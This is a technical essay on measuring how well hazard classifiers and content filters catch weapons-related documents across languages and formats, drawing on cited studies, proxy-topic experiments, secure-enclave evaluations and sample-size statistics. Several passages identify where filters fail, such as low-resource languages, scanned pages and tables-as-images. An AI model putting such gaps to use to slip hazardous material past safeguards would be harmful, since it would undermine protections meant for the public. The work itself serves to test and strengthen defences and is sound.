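The team tried six classification methods. One was a small language model finetuned on labelled examples, and another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about harmful content. Two methods compared how well an ordinary model and a model primed with harmful text could predict each document. Of the other two, one used word statistics and one used a list of sensitive names. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 on the synthetic documents, at 0.96, followed by the finetuned one at 0.94. The team didn't score the list of names, which was meant to catch only some of the harms.

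Running Claude on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the finetuned classifier. They also tried combining that classifier with either the prompted classifier or the list of names. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents, and tested both on WMDP questions.

With the finetuned classifier alone, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

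1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Adding the list of names did not consistently improve results. When the prompted classifier was added, the models scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained without any filter.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm may be hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from examples. The way they combined the classifiers may have contributed. If the second step of their "two-step classifier" reviewed only what the first had flagged, it could have weakened the filter, but that wouldn't explain the slight increase.

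The synthetic hazards and the final test both came from WMDP questions, so they shared their subject matter, but the F1 scores still failed to predict which filter would work. Synthetic scans and lectures would probably differ from real ones even more. A filter that misses obvious synthetic hazards will probably miss real ones too, but a high score is weak evidence that it will catch them, and a lead of 0.02 in F1 is no reason to choose one classifier over another.

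The training experiment measured what the filter let through by its effect on a model, without any labelled hazardous documents. A developer could adapt this to retrieval by giving a search tool to a model trained on filtered data and asking it proxy questions with the hazard filter on and off. If the scores were nearly the same, the filter would be letting most of the useful pages through. This test includes real pages in whatever languages and formats the search returns, but it covers only proxy knowledge and doesn't identify the missed pages.

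### Nuclear labels checked by a government agency

A private company can't fully judge its own test for nuclear weapons knowledge because governments classify much of the relevant information. Anthropic therefore built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The agency's staff had already spent a year testing Claude models for nuclear risks in a secure environment.

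The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran it on hundreds of synthetic prompts based on the agency's examples, and sent back the results. The NNSA checked the results against the expected labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process. This let them test the classifier without releasing classified material or sharing users' conversations.

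The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false positives among 80 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 3.7%. On real traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. A later step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless.

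Anthropic also describes an accidental blind test in which its classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts sent by its own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. A developer could run a similar test on purpose by placing proxy documents among real search results and counting how many of them the filter blocks.

The 94.8% figure applies only to dangers the agency could describe at a shareable level. It also comes from conversations, so it may not carry over to documents. The same procedure could work for synthetic documents in other languages, but the agency would need reviewers who have the right clearance and can read each language.

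### A harmless topic declared forbidden

A developer can avoid hazardous material by treating a harmless topic as forbidden during an experiment. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* did this with medicine because the researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their classifiers reached an F1 of 0.94 for whole documents and 0.89 for single tokens. The researchers could also publish examples of correct and incorrect labels, which would be risky with weapons documents.

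Pottery glazes would suit a test of a retrieval filter. The subject has specialist terms, exact quantities and firing temperatures, and it appears in old scanned manuals, diagrams, tables and videos in many languages. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Write a rule that forbids glaze recipes and firing schedules but allows the history of pottery and general advice on kilns.
2. Collect real documents on both sides of that line in every language and format, and have potters who read the language label them.
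3. Train a classifier in the same way as the real one. If the real one learned mostly from English papers, this one should too.
4. Run every document through the same extraction, chunking and scoring steps as in the deployed system.
5. Calculate the miss rate and false-positive rate for each language and format, and trace each miss to its cause.

This would reveal skipped figures, poor OCR, split tables and weak transfer between languages, and other researchers could repeat the whole test. It would not test the deployed classifier, which has never learned to flag glazes.

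Telling an existing guard about the new rule is unlikely to solve this. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested guard models on rules a business might set, such as a ban on offering refunds or a limit of three sentences per reply. Llama Guard 3, given a custom category for breaking these rules, had an F1 of only 13.1%. The test was deliberately hard, with dozens of rules in some policies, but a guard can evidently do badly on a harmless rule even if it handles its original categories well. The developer would have to train a new classifier, so the experiment with the harmless rule tests the method and the rest of the system.

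The miss rate for glazes could underestimate the miss rate for real hazards. Models sometimes refuse to translate, transcribe or judge dangerous text, but nothing in a glaze recipe should trigger a refusal. They may also handle pottery terms in Hindi better than weapons terms, especially if their developers removed weapons documents from the training data. But some hazardous documents contain alarming words that make them easier to recognise.

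### One document in many forms

A developer can test the deployed classifier without retraining it by using parallel renderings, which are versions of one document in several languages and formats. PolyGuardPrompts uses this approach for conversations in 17 languages. For a hazard filter, the developer could start with a harmless textbook chapter on how vaccines work, which is close enough to sensitive biology to get a moderate score. They would then translate it, print and scan it, turn its tables into images and record someone reading it aloud.

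The chapter should score below the threshold in every form, so the developer has to compare scores instead of verdicts. The developer should also check how much of the text reaches the classifier in each version. The numbers below are invented.

| Version | Words extracted correctly | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|
| English web page | 100% | 0.42 |
| English scan | 97% | 0.40 |
| Hindi web page | 100% | 0.15 |
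| Hindi scan | 70% | 0.04 |

In this example, the classifier receives the Hindi web page intact and still gives it a much lower score, so better extraction wouldn't help. The further drop for the Hindi scan probably comes from OCR errors.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, used a similar check for reading errors. They gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and first had each model transcribe the image. Even on questions that a model had transcribed correctly, it gave the same answer in all three forms only 6.6% to 90.7% of the time, depending on the model. Correct OCR therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will treat a scan like the original text.

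File formats can matter even when every version is plain text. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put 1,000 cases, such as medical questions and credit records, into four text-based formats and uploaded each version three times to four companies' services, for 48,000 runs in total. The decision changed with the format in 41.33% of cases on average. The services used older models such as GPT-4o. Many also gave inconsistent answers on the same file, so some of the changes may be random. A filter test should therefore score each version several times if the classifier's output varies.

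Averages can hide changes in individual decisions. On the medical questions, Anthropic's service was right 55.43% of the time with one format and 57.16% with another, but the two formats led to different decisions in 16.14% of cases. A filter could have the same recall on web pages and spreadsheets while missing different documents in each, so testers should compare its decisions on each document across formats.

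The versions may also differ in content. *SEAM* (2025), a benchmark with matching texts and images, gives an example from chess. The standard text notation records whether a player may still castle, but a picture of the board doesn't always show this. Similarly, a plot may show a trend without the exact values in the table behind it. A lower score for the plot than for the table would then be partly correct.

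Translation can change the content too. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, and found heavy reliance on text translated from English. In one project, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and altered the meaning of other passages. Another project cut the error rate in its Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by having a language model adapt them and humans correct them. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which built matching tests in 11 languages, also concludes that accurate translations still need further quality checks.

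Tests written by native speakers are more realistic, but their scores are hard to compare between languages. Mustafa and Wu describe a hate speech competition in which the best system did better in Bodo, a language with very little training text, than in English. The organisers attribute this partly to clearer labels and easier items in the Bodo data. Parallel versions are therefore better for finding the cause of a gap, and native documents for estimating how a filter handles real sources.

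The existing benchmarks in the review are also of little use for testing formats, because 34 of the 37 contain only text. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks don't assess false positives. Some gaps between languages are extreme. WildGuard had an F1 of 78.89% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 2.32% on Tamil. Mustafa scored benchmark quality mostly alone, and agreement with a second scorer was only moderate, but these counts and results depend less on such judgements.

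Parallel versions can't establish a miss rate for real hazards, because whether a drop in score lets a hazardous document through depends on how far above the threshold it would otherwise score.

### Harmless documents that look dangerous

A test also needs harmless documents, and the choice of these can hide a weakness. Balani and Panda (September 2026) studied this in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, using simple classifiers that, like MultiGuard, read a model's internal representations. They trained the classifiers only on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages.

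The easy test combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

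| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Hard harmless prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 |

The classifier looks nearly perfect in every language on the easy test, but barely beats chance in Amharic on the hard test. The average drop across the three low-resource languages was 0.276, and a second model, Aya Expanse, had a similar drop of 0.251.

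If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the developer accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter would catch roughly 88% of harmful prompts at an AUROC of 0.977 and roughly 8% at 0.561.

Translation quality doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored nearly the same when Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, but the drop was 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens per word explains at most part of the pattern, because Hindi needed about as many as Amharic but had a much smaller drop.

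The harmful prompts also changed between the two tests, which may account for some of the drop from 0.977 to 0.561. The paper describes XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as safe requests, apparently by mistake, since the counts match the benchmark's own labels. The classifiers judged short prompts rather than documents. Even so, a drop this large casts doubt on any multilingual test whose harmless items are obviously harmless.

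Good hard examples for a hazard filter would include safety manuals, papers on disease surveillance and histories of weapons programmes. Because these are harmless, developers can collect and share them openly in every language and format. Developers can therefore measure false positives thoroughly without secret data, and need special protection only for the hazardous half of the test.

### Sensitive documents held by a trusted body

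Measuring a filter's recall on real hazards requires someone to hold hazardous documents. *TRUCE* (2024) describes an arrangement in which a third party receives both the model and the private test, runs the test and keeps both secret. For weapons documents, the third party could be a government laboratory whose staff already handle such material. The laboratory would run the developer's filter on its own documents and return only totals, such as 41 of 50 Thai scans flagged.

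Special hardware can reduce the trust this requires. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the company operating the machine can't read it. Before uploading anything, the developer and the evaluator both check a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The developer then uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the test, and the test runs only after both have approved the code. At the end, the enclave sends out the agreed results and shuts down.

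An earlier trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used harmless stand-ins for the secret model and the secret test questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the model was GPT-2, the questions came from a public biology dataset, and the run took less than two hours. The pilot that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026 used a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, including some on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

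Participants still had to trust Google more than the design intends. The protection normally fails only if the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's fingerprint, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all of its code. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the last two problems and plan to address them. They put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort.

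A hazard filter would be easier than a chatbot to test this way. In the pilot, staff at the evaluation institute AVERI had to decrypt and judge the model's replies. A filter returns only a score, so a program can count the misses. People would still have to label the documents in advance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* found that automatic judges need human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

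Of these designs, only this one can measure recall on real hazards, but the developer learns little about why the filter missed a document. If the total for Thai scans is low, the developer could investigate with Thai scans about glazes. The totals need protection too, since a public list of weak formats would help people evade the filter. The trusted body should also limit the number of tests, because a developer who submits fifty versions and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck, even without seeing any of the documents.

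The body could keep its library small by storing each hazardous document once. It could produce the translations and scans inside the enclave for each test and delete them afterwards.

### How many documents a test needs

A perfect result on a small test proves very little. If a filter misses none of n independent hazardous documents, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

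upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for medical trials with no adverse events. For more than about 30 documents, 3/n is a good approximation. The last column of the table multiplies n by 102, the number of combinations of 17 languages and 6 formats.

| Documents with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate | Documents for 17 languages in 6 formats |
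|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,060 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,600 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 214,200 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of harmful replies. If a model gives harmful replies to 1 in 1,000 prompts, a 313-prompt benchmark has a 73% chance of finding none.

Even 30,600 documents wouldn't guarantee a miss rate below 1% in every combination. If the true rate were exactly 1% everywhere, about five of the 102 combinations would still have no misses by chance. To give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% in every combination, the test would need 759 documents per combination, or 77,418 in total.

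The files counted here need not all contain different information. A trusted body could produce 102 versions of each of 300 hazardous originals. This keeps the library much smaller, but any bias in the choice of originals then affects every language and format. The originals also have to be independent. Three hundred pages from ten reports would be much weaker evidence, because a filter that misses one page of a report will probably miss others.

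Finding a large gap takes far fewer documents than proving a very low miss rate. If a filter misses 5% of English web pages and 20% of Hindi scans, a test with 75 separate documents of each kind has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all 102 combinations at that sample size would take 7,650 files, but a developer could use fewer by testing only the combinations that its agents open.
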